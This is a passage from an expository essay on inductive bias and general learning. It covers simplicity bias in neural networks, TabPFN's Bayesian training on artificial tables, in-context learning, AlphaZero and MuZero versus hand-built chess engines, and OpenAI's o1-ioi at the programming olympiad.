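These experiments show that networks favour simplicity, but not that this preference is why they learn well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the connection by weakening the preference (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025). Each task was a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of seven yes/no inputs. The networks learned from 64 of the 128 combinations and had to predict the answers for the other 64.

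About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any given set of 64 answers. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance, as Wolpert's theorem would lead us to expect. An ordinary network did much better when the true rule was simple. A second network started with more widely spread random numbers, which weakens the preference for simple rules. It also fitted the training answers perfectly, but it made many more mistakes than the first on new combinations when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both networks did badly.

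Mingard and colleagues explain the difference by counting rules. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of possible rules. In the ordinary network, it also roughly halves the probability of any particular rule, so the two effects cancel out and the network has a reasonable chance of learning a simple rule. In the altered network, the simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but there were so many complex rules that the network usually learned one of those. A learner apparently needs a very strong bias toward simplicity, and a slightly weaker one can ruin its performance.

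Changing the starting numbers might have affected the networks in other ways. But the researchers could predict fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' rules would be, using only the preferences of untrained networks and how well rules of each complexity fit the data. They also found that a wider spread of starting numbers led to worse results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, although these tasks were too large for the same detailed analysis. This makes their study the best evidence here that a preference for simplicity helps networks learn.

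Training can strengthen the preference, as it did in GPT-2. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in networks whose parameters can take only two values.

### What "simple" means

Each of these experiments uses a different measure of simplicity. The GPT-3 experiment used the size of a formula, the untrained GPT-2 experiment used the length of a repeated unit, and Mingard and colleagues used how much a standard kind of compression shortened a rule's list of answers. None of these is Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. Compressed size can differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π, but ordinary compression software shortens them no more than it would random digits.

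Goldblum and colleagues accept that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, do a limited amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out many simple procedures that need more steps. Solomonoff's predictor has no such limit. Networks may therefore miss patterns that are simple in Solomonoff's sense, and a proof that his predictor can learn something doesn't guarantee that a network can.

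In theory, how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it, just as it depends on the reference machine in Solomonoff's method. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, concludes that no notion of simplicity is privileged, but the proof allows arbitrarily contrived languages. It is more remarkable that several ordinary measures of simplicity all show a similar bias toward simplicity in networks, though none was designed to detect it.

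Scientists also use the word "simple" in two senses, according to *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025). A model can be simple because it has few parts or because it could fit only a narrow range of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and matter, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions. A network with millions of parameters isn't simple in the first sense, but the way it learns may still lead it to a simple rule.

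### Whether simple answers are true

Shalizi, who doubts that the truth is simple, complains in *Occam's Razor* that almost every attempt to justify the razor begs the question, changes the subject or makes massive assumptions about the world. The prior that Lattimore and Hutter use is such an assumption. Dubova and colleagues add that very complex models have succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins and improving climate forecasts. The simpler assumption can also be the worse one in everyday cases. It is reasonable to assume at first that an untested drug does nothing, but not that aspirin has no side effects, because aspirin is known to affect the body.

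These examples count more against scientists' preference for elegant theories than against general learning. A million-bit rule would be far too complicated as a theory, but it is very simple compared with a billion random labels. For a learner to avoid the limit in Wolpert's theorem, the world only has to be simpler than random in a way the learner can use.

A more practical danger is that the simplest rule works only on the data at hand. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a network may learn to recognise grass. The network will then do well on other photographs from the same source but fail when it sees a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is probably a shortcut of this kind, and suggests that learners avoid it. Goldblum and colleagues tested their image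 networks on new rows from the same tables, so their experiment can't show how common such failures are.

### Comparing a shared bias with a specialised design

Most of these experiments compare a learner with chance, which is the right way to test Wolpert's assumption but gives little evidence about whether a specialised learner would do better. An image network that predicts flight delays better than chance might still be less accurate than a program designed for tables. Researchers have compared TabPFN, a network built to handle unfamiliar tables, with such programs. Mingard and colleagues make the same distinction. They try to explain why networks generalise at all and leave aside how to improve a network that already does, for which they expect other biases to matter.

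Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues shows how much design can matter even among general-purpose image networks. They compared GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with a larger transformer, and then combined the two. The combination relied on GoogLeNet unless the data gave it a reason to use the transformer. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
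|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| Transformer | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so both networks do far better than chance, but they are 22 points apart. The transformer does better on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. The combined system nearly matches the better network each time, so nobody has to choose between them by hand. But it does this by containing both designs, so it is as much a well-managed collection of specialists as a single general learner.

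Goldblum and colleagues also calculate that if a computer made such a choice by testing 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeping the best, that model's error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so choosing a specialised design for each task takes little data. Training 100 million models would be impractical, though, and the procedure can find a good design only if someone has already included one among the candidates.

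## A network trained to make Bayesian predictions from unfamiliar tables

Goldblum and colleagues trained a new network for each table, whereas TabPFN, a program that appeared in 2022, uses one trained network for every table. Its designers chose a prior that favours simple explanations and trained the network to imitate Bayesian updating, so it is probably the most literal attempt to cover many tasks with these two principles.

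In a typical task, a program is given a hospital's table with one row per patient and columns for measurements such as age and blood pressure. The last column, the label, records whether the patient recovered. For new patients this column is blank, and the program has to predict it. Banks and laboratories have similar problems, but the same number can mean entirely different things in two tables, so knowledge from one is hard to apply to another. For about twenty years, the best programs were usually gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small flow charts of yes/no questions, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Users train new trees for each table and often spend hours tuning the settings.

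### Training on artificial tables

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method behind TabPFN, which they call a prior-data fitted network. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random rule from the prior.
2. Use the rule to generate a table, including the labels.
3. Hide some of the labels and have the network predict them from the other rows.
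4. Adjust the network's parameters so that it gives the correct labels a higher probability.

Training stops after millions of artificial tables. A user can then give the network a real table with some labels missing, and the network predicts them. Its parameters no longer change, so it learns about the new table only in the sense that its predictions depend on the rows it receives. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

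The prior is a program that generates tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, based theirs partly on random causal models, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. If the variables had names, smoking might reduce lung capacity in one model, which in turn reduces running speed. The program chooses how many variables to use, connects them at random, gives each connection a random formula and feeds in random numbers at the start. Some variables become columns, one becomes the label, and the rest stay hidden.

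Hollmann and colleagues made models with few variables and parameters more probable, citing Occam's razor. In a later version, models with 20 variables are together about half as probable as models with 10. But there are far more ways to connect 20 variables than 10, so any particular model with 20 is much less probable than any particular model with 10.

### Why the training approximates Bayesian updating

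Coins are easier to follow than tables. A computer draws a coin from the batch in which one coin in a hundred has two heads, tosses it six times and shows the network the first five results. The network then gives a probability that the sixth is heads, and its penalty is the log loss.

Over millions of rounds, the network will often see five heads. The coin is two-headed in 24% of those rounds, so the sixth toss is heads in about 62% of them. Here is the average penalty for three answers the network could give after five heads:

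| Probability given to heads | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 62% | 0.96 bits |
| 90% | 1.35 bits |

The best answer is 62%, which is also the Bayesian prediction. The computer draws coins in proportion to the prior, so the results that follow five heads occur at the frequencies given by Bayes' rule, and nobody has to program the rule into the network.

The same reasoning works for tables. Let *D* be the rows with visible labels, *x* a new row and *y* its hidden label. Let *p* be the Bayesian prediction under the prior and *q* the network's prediction. Then

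average of −log *q*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = average of H(*p*) + average of KL(*p*, *q*)

Here H(*p*) is the expected loss of the Bayesian prediction, which the network can't change. KL(*p*, *q*) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the Bayesian ones, and is zero only when they are the same. Reducing the average loss therefore brings the network closer to Bayesian prediction.

Müller and colleagues checked this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves for which a computer can calculate the exact Bayesian answer. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from that answer. But the proof concerns the average over tables drawn from the prior. Kinds of table that are very rare under the prior have almost no effect on training, so the network may handle them badly.

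### Results on real tables

In the first test, Müller and colleagues used about 20 real datasets and gave each method only 30 labelled rows at a time. Their best network ranked ahead of all its competitors, including XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. It took 13 seconds for the whole test, while tuning and running XGBoost took almost 21 hours. The 2022 version of TabPFN could use up to 1,000 labelled rows. On 18 datasets, it beat boosted trees and matched automatic systems that had an hour to try different methods, while taking less than a second per dataset.

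Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, extended the program to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They trained it on about 130 million artificial tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. They then tested it on 29 real datasets with categories as labels and 28 with numbers. Its strongest single opponent was usually CatBoost, another program for boosted trees. The table gives average scores on a scale where the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

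| Method | Predicting categories | Predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories and 4.8 seconds to predict numbers, while the tuned methods had up to four hours. TabPFN's default version also beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many kinds of model, at predicting categories. TabPFN needed five minutes of tuning to beat AutoGluon at predicting numbers.

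This scale can make small differences look large, because the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0 even if they are only a percentage point apart. It is easier to interpret the finding that TabPFN, given half the labelled rows, did as well as the default version of CatBoost did with all of them, apparently because of the network's prior.

TabPFN can beat methods designed for a particular kind of problem. LASSO, for example, fits a formula in which only a few columns matter. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) reports that TabPFN sometimes predicts better than LASSO even when LASSO's assumptions are true.

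### Where models tuned to each dataset still win

The company Prior Labs now develops TabPFN. The version it released in May 2026 can handle a million rows, according to its report *TabPFN-3* (2026). TabPFN-3.5 followed in September and ranks first on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets (Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5*, 2026). It leads AutoGluon by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons, and takes a fifth of the time. Its closest rivals use the same approach. One of them, Google's TabFM, also learned from artificial tables and beats heavily tuned conventional methods, according to Google Research's *Introducing TabFM*.

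TabArena chooses its test rows at random, so they resemble the rows with labels. Real uses are often harder. A hospital may want predictions from a program that has seen only other hospitals' patients, or a bank may want to use last year's transactions to detect fraud this year. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) assembled 142 datasets that include such cases and compared three pretrained networks, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight methods that train on each dataset separately. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, and others helped to develop competing methods.

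The pretrained networks clearly won on half the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another 20%. They clearly lost on the remaining 42. They tended to do worse when a dataset had more than 100,000 labelled rows, or when the test rows came from a group missing from the labelled data, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-2.6 can't use more than 100,000 rows, so the researchers gave it the score of a simple method on the largest datasets. But TabPFN-3, which has no such limit, also fell far behind on them.

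Prior Labs got a different result on 13 large datasets of its own, where TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours. The difference may be partly because Purucker and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks, which improved greatly with tuning. TabPFN-3.5 has since taken first place overall on their benchmark. Tuned neural networks still do best on large datasets and on predictions about new groups or later periods, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best methods on those predictions when there are at most 100,000 rows.

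Pretrained networks don't always do better on small datasets either. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues state the result of their medical comparison in its title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026).

The weakness on large datasets is roughly what we should expect, because a good prior helps most when data are scarce. With a million rows, a conventional method can learn from the data much of what TabPFN's prior provides, and it can adjust all its parameters to that one dataset. Another possible explanation is that the 2025 version of TabPFN was trained on at most 2,048 labelled rows at a time. Nobody has separated these explanations, but in either case training on the particular task still has advantages.

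### What the designers put into the prior

TabPFN's prior contains much more than a preference for simplicity. In the 2025 version, some artificial variables depend on others through decision trees, some columns contain categories, some values are missing, and many of the artificial tables include columns unrelated to the label. Real tables have all these features, and the network learned to deal with them because its designers put them into the training data. The network's design also reflects the structure of tables, since it compares each cell with others in its row and then with others in its column.

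Real data also influenced the prior. Müller and colleagues used six real datasets to adjust theirs, and Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings of the 2025 prior by testing candidates on real development datasets. They kept these separate from the test datasets, so the network hadn't seen the answers, but its prior still reflected experience of what real tables are like.

Later versions added more structure to the prior, often in response to failures. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapidly oscillating patterns, so Prior Labs improved how TabPFN-3's prior generates them. It also added artificial tables with locations, changes over time, or test rows unlike the labelled ones. For TabPFN-3.5, the company added tables in which the test rows come from a new group, since Purucker and colleagues had found a weakness on such tables.

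This is knowledge of a very broad family of tasks, rather than of a particular task such as predicting recovery from surgery. The results are therefore strong evidence that one model can make predictions for thousands of unrelated tables, but weaker evidence that simplicity and Bayesian updating are enough. The experiments test the whole prior at once, so they don't show how much of TabPFN's success comes from its preference for simple models.

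The method extends beyond tables, but it needs a new prior to do so. To classify handwritten letters, Müller and colleagues wrote a prior that generated random arrangements of straight lines. This took only 55 lines of code, although they also trained the network further on real alphabets. The result fits Sterkenburg and Grünwald's compromise, in which each family of tasks has its own set of assumptions.

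Sharing one network across different prediction tasks on tables seems to do little harm. Earlier versions of TabPFN used separate networks to predict categories and numbers, while TabPFN-3.5 uses one network for both, with separate parts only for reading labels and producing answers. It also forecasts time series better than an earlier version that Prior Labs specialised for forecasting. TabPFN-3.5 is larger and newer, so these comparisons don't fairly test Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that specialists do better when resources are equal. But they show that a specialist's advantage can be smaller than the improvement from one version of a general system to the next.

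*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a separate program to infer which variables caused which from the activity in TabPFN's middle layers. The program did this better than traditional methods for finding causes. TabPFN may therefore use a shared internal mechanism to represent the causal structure of each new table, but the result doesn't prove that the network uses this information to make predictions.

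### Learning from examples in a prompt

Large language models can also learn from examples without changing their parameters. A model that wasn't trained specifically to complete lists of translations will probably continue "cat: chat, dog: chien, bread:" with "pain", the French word for bread.

In 2021, Xie and colleagues argued that a language model learns from examples in its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. The model is trained to predict the next word in a vast number of documents. To do this well, it has to infer what kind of document it is processing, since a recipe and a contract continue differently. It can infer what a list of examples has in common in the same way. Each example makes some tasks more probable and others less, starting from a prior that reflects how common different kinds of text were in the training data.

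The mathematics behind TabPFN gives this idea some support, because language models also learn by reducing log loss, and the ideal predictor of their training text would be Bayesian. But a real model only approximates that ideal, and a list of bare examples may be unlike most of its training text.

Experiments with small transformers show that the idea is feasible. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a transformer trained on artificial problems matched the best possible Bayesian predictions closely, though less closely as the problems became more complicated. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to estimate the hidden quantities in common statistical models, along with the uncertainty about them. The estimates were about as good as those from standard methods that start afresh on each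 dataset. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer with the exact Bayesian answer on problems where a computer can calculate it, and the difference was very small relative to the errors both made. All these networks, like TabPFN, trained on problems from a known prior, so the results don't show whether a transformer learns to do the same from ordinary text.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models directly. Suppose a model sees the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and has to predict the next patient's result. It could answer immediately, or first invent results for more patients. Invented results contain no new information, so a Bayesian's prediction should be the same on average either way. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

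Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, sequences of random results to continue. After 50 results like those of a biased coin, most models stayed consistent with a Bayesian for another 25 results, although GPT-4 often didn't. When the continuation was 100 results long, more models departed from Bayesian behaviour. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from it in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did so when the data were written descriptions of patients' symptoms and illnesses. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as they saw more data. The researchers conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

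These results rule out exact Bayesian inference, at least for the models tested, but a model that approximates it could also fail over a long sequence. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would have a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by concentrating on short continuations, and some models failed even there. Another possible defence is that the test assumes the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian who suspected a trend could fail it, and a model trained on many documents might reasonably predict trends.

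Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on the coin sequences because OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions. The mathematical argument would then no longer fully apply, since this training rewards more than predicting text accurately. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so newer ones may behave differently. For now, Bayesian inference is a useful approximate description of how language models learn from examples, but it doesn't predict their behaviour reliably.

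Even if the description were exact, the examples would explain only a small part of the model's success. Two pairs of words can only indicate that the task is translation into French. The model learned the French for "bread" from its training text. TabPFN has to learn more from the examples, because its artificial training tables contain no information about how blood pressure affects recovery.

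## Board-game programs from Deep Blue to AlphaZero

TabPFN uses the same trained network for every table. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero instead uses one learning procedure for chess, shogi and Go but trains a new network for each game. Chess is an especially useful case because engineers have built champion programs both by writing down what chess players know and by letting a program learn it.

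### Deep Blue's built-in chess knowledge

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It ran on 30 connected computers, each with 16 chips designed for chess, and examined an average of 200 million positions per second. The chips used over 8,000 features of a position to estimate which side was winning. Their designers tried to include every rule they could find in chess books for judging positions. They also added rules for the known weaknesses of chess computers, left room for more in case new weaknesses appeared, and consulted the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

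Later chess programs followed much the same plan. Stockfish, which won the main computer championship in 2016, scored a position by adding up hand-designed features such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. It also used a list of good opening moves and a table of perfect play for endings with up to six or seven pieces. It looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. If a move lets the opponent win a queen for nothing, and the program has already found a better move, it needn't examine the opponent's other replies.

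Alpha-beta search works for many games, and the best shogi programs also used it, but Deep Blue's evaluation features, opening book and endgame databases were useful only for chess. As the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out, Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts.

### How AlphaZero learns a game

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which adapted the method to all three games. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

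AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns from the results of its games and has no examples of good moves to copy. It starts with random parameters and repeats these steps:

1. The network receives a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. The program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program includes this estimate in the average for every move along the line.
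3. The program chooses a move at random, with more chance for moves that more simulations tried. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the real results and its move probabilities are closer to the proportions of simulations that tried each move.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The second step is called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point, a simulation takes the move with the highest score, which is approximately

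score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N ÷ (1 + *n*)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves. Here is an invented example after 100 simulations, with results rescaled so that 0 is a loss and 1 is a win:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations so far | Average result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
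| A | 60% | 60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| B | 30% | 25 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| C | 10% | 15 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The network gave move C a low probability, but the positions that follow it have scored well, so the next simulation tries C again. If this continues, C will receive most of the 800 simulations, and training will raise the network's probability for C. The search thus corrects the network, which makes later searches more efficient.

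Training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the real result *z* and the estimate *v*. The second is the log loss of the network's move probabilities *p* against the search proportions π. The third is a small penalty on large parameters θ, which acts as a soft inductive bias.

### Training and results

Training took 700,000 steps, each using 4,096 positions, and 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. DeepMind's summary of the final results, *AlphaZero* (2018), gives the same figures as the full paper:

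| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake an earlier champion program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |
| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Games AlphaZero won | 15.5% | 91.2% | 61% |

AlphaZero won 155 of its 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, drew 839 and lost six, a clear but not enormous lead of about 50 Elo points. These games allowed three hours each plus 15 seconds a move, whereas an earlier match had given each program one minute per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong collection of openings. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the contest could not be exactly equal. But AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and still won when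 given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

AlphaZero trained at chess for only nine hours, but used 5,000 processors. The first report on it, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), gives the total as 44 million training games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The results show that the method can reach a very high standard in three games, but not that it learns efficiently from experience.

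### What the designers still supplied

AlphaZero had no human games to learn from and no rules about good play, but its designers gave it several things for each game:

- **The rules.** The search used a perfect simulator to determine which moves were legal, what position followed each one and who had won.
- **A description of the board.** The network received grids of numbers, 17 for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. One grid might mark the player's own knights, and others recorded facts such as whether castling was still allowed.
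- **A description of the moves.** The network's output had a place for each of 4,672 possible moves in chess, 11,259 in shogi and 362 in Go.
- **A few settings.** The designers adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. They also set a maximum game length, and in the final version the schedule for reducing the size of training adjustments differed between games.

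The encoding of moves seems to have mattered little. When the researchers used a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, the results were almost the same, although training was slightly slower.

AlphaZero's network design came from Go and suits Go better than chess. It is convolutional, like the networks that Goldblum and colleagues tried on tables, and the assumptions behind such networks fit Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and concern neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its row, and a queen can attack from the far side of the board. The design worked for chess anyway, which is good evidence that it wasn't narrowly fitted to one game. The designers also removed a trick that helped only with Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected positions, which doesn't change their value in Go, to get eight times as much training data. AlphaZero did without this and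 still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

All three games have fixed rules, two players, a grid and no hidden information, so this is evidence of generality within a family of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly write that the newer "general" methods still succeed by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks.

### A shared method and separate networks

The AlphaZero researchers trained a separate network for each game, each starting from random parameters. The networks all learned by the same method, but nothing that one learned at chess helped another to learn Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well. The chess network would have to be changed before it could even take a Go position as input, because its inputs describe a smaller board and different pieces.

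AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, so the experiment didn't test whether what a network learns from chess would help it play Go. The engineers did reuse their own work across games. They had tuned the search settings for AlphaGo Zero on Go, and AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games.

AlphaZero improves its guesses by looking ahead, then learns from the improved guesses and the results of its games. These are the method's main principles, and they also differ from Occam's razor and Bayesian updating. Those two principles may still matter, because the network plausibly needs a preference for simple patterns to judge positions outside its 44 million training games, which cover only a tiny fraction of chess. The AlphaZero experiments didn't test this by varying that preference.

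### MuZero and Atari games

A successor called MuZero also learns to predict the consequences of its moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces AlphaZero's simulator with a network that has three parts. The first turns a board or screen into a set of numbers called the internal state. The second uses that state and a possible action to predict the next state and any immediate reward. The third estimates the value of a state and the best actions. Training requires only accurate predictions of reward, value and good actions, so the internal state needn't represent the whole board.

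MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It was given the legal moves in the actual position and the correct result at the end of each game, so the common description of it as learning "without the rules" is not entirely accurate. It was not given the legal moves in the positions it simulated while searching ahead.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* states that a variant of the first successful Go algorithm broke records in chess and that "the same algorithm" also excelled at Atari games. The Atari claim is wrong if "the same algorithm" means AlphaZero, which needed a simulator of the rules and was designed for two-player games with a single result at the end. MuZero played both board games and Atari games, after changes that allowed for one player and for points scored during play.

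Even MuZero used somewhat different settings for board games and Atari games. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and its inputs, exploration schedule and way of measuring some errors also differed. It is fair to call this one algorithm because the core of the method stayed the same, but MuZero was trained separately on each Atari game, so no single trained player handled them all.

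Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program, which it beat on 42 games. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less experience reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

Search helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. Its Go play kept improving with more thinking time, but its Atari play stopped improving at around 100 simulations and was already good with only one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because its predictions were less accurate in Atari games. The same method can therefore succeed on different tasks for partly different reasons.

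### The bitter lesson

People often cite AlphaZero in support of an argument that the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton made in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. He says that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then slows, and search and learning on cheaper, faster computers eventually do better. He gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

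Search was crucial to Deep Blue, but the machine also contained thousands of hand-designed features. This makes it a more mixed example than Sutton suggests when he treats it as a victory for massive search over researchers who wanted programs to understand chess. AlphaZero fits his lesson better because it replaced those features with learning. Sutton also allows that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain other assumptions about images, so the history supports building in less knowledge rather than none.

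Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Sutton's lesson is compatible with specialisation, because a program can concentrate on one domain without containing human knowledge of it. AlphaZero's designers, for example, put almost no chess strategy into the program, but the network that played chess could use all its parameters for that game. Sutton's argument is about how to build learners, so it doesn't imply that one trained system should play every game. AlphaZero doesn't show that a specialist is better either, because DeepMind didn't compare it with a single network that learned all three games with the same resources.

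### Chess engines after AlphaZero

Chess programmers later combined the two approaches. Leela Chess Zero, an open project, adopted AlphaZero's method. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions in 2020, and in 2024 they removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. They kept alpha-beta search and many chess-specific shortcuts, and Stockfish again won most of the major computer tournaments. Silver and colleagues had already written in 2017 that some conventional techniques would probably improve AlphaZero too.

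These engines are still specialized. Learning has replaced much of the human knowledge in Stockfish, as Sutton would predict, but the program can't play Go, and its developers have spent years tuning its search for chess.

### Chess in general language models

A language model can play chess by continuing the written record of a game, without being given a board or a search procedure. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini had a model play at least a few thousand moves without an invalid one, which requires keeping track of checks, castling rights and other details that depend on earlier moves. In another test that year, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 150 games against Stockfish at various strengths and 30 against GPT-4. The tester put its rating at about 1,800, the level of a good club player, and 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. Those models are several generations old, so the rating is a poor guide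 to what language models can do today.

At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*, an April event for company founders and researchers, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy recalled that chess improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributed this to "a huge amount of chess data" that somebody at OpenAI decided to add, rather than to general improvement (transcript, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). He gave no source for the claim beyond having seen it on the internet.

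The claim has some support from OpenAI. The commenter karvonenadam, who trained language models on chess games, cites a paper by OpenAI's superalignment researchers, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to the comment, the paper reports that GPT-4's training data included a filtered set of chess games. That confirms that GPT-4 was trained on chess games, but not that GPT-3.5 was trained on fewer of them or that adding more caused the improvement. The 2023 test also complicates Karpathy's account, because the version of GPT-3.5 tested played much better than GPT-4.

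Other signs suggest that OpenAI's models learned from a lot of chess. In one sample of documents they generated, 4% were chess games. Game records are short, so chess was probably a smaller share of the text, perhaps 1% or less. The models may also have received extra chess in later training. The kind of chess data seems to matter as well. In karvonenadam's tests, a model trained entirely on games involving Stockfish played 100 to 200 Elo points better, although Stockfish was also the opponent in the tests, which may have favoured that model.

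Chess-specific data probably explains much of these models' skill, but nobody has measured how much by publishing a comparison of two large models whose training differs only in the chess games. A language model that plays chess and writes essays is shared across different tasks, unlike AlphaZero, but its chess may still depend on knowledge it uses for nothing else.

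## General and specialised AI in programming contests and mathematics

Chess engines and language models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much specialised design helps. Programming contests allow a closer comparison, because OpenAI has tested both a language model that people adapted to one contest and a later model without most of those adaptations.

The contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly competition for school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to write programs that solve six problems. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. If the problem is to find the shortest route through a road network, one subtask might use networks of 20 towns and another networks of 100,000. A program that tries every route may pass the first but will run out of time on the second. Contestants can submit up to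 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts.

### OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI trained its model o1 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. To make o1-ioi, it gave o1 further training on hard programming problems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also describes the procedure that people designed for choosing the programs to submit:

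1. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Run them on 256 random test inputs, produced by other programs that the model wrote, and group the programs whose outputs are all the same.
3. Score each group by a learned estimate of its programs' quality, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem from the best groups, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

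Two programs that agree on all 256 inputs will probably succeed or fail together, so submitting both would usually waste an attempt. The designers set the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.

o1-ioi entered the 2024 contest live, under the same rules as the students, and scored 213 points out of 600. This put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen programs per problem would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure added 57. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

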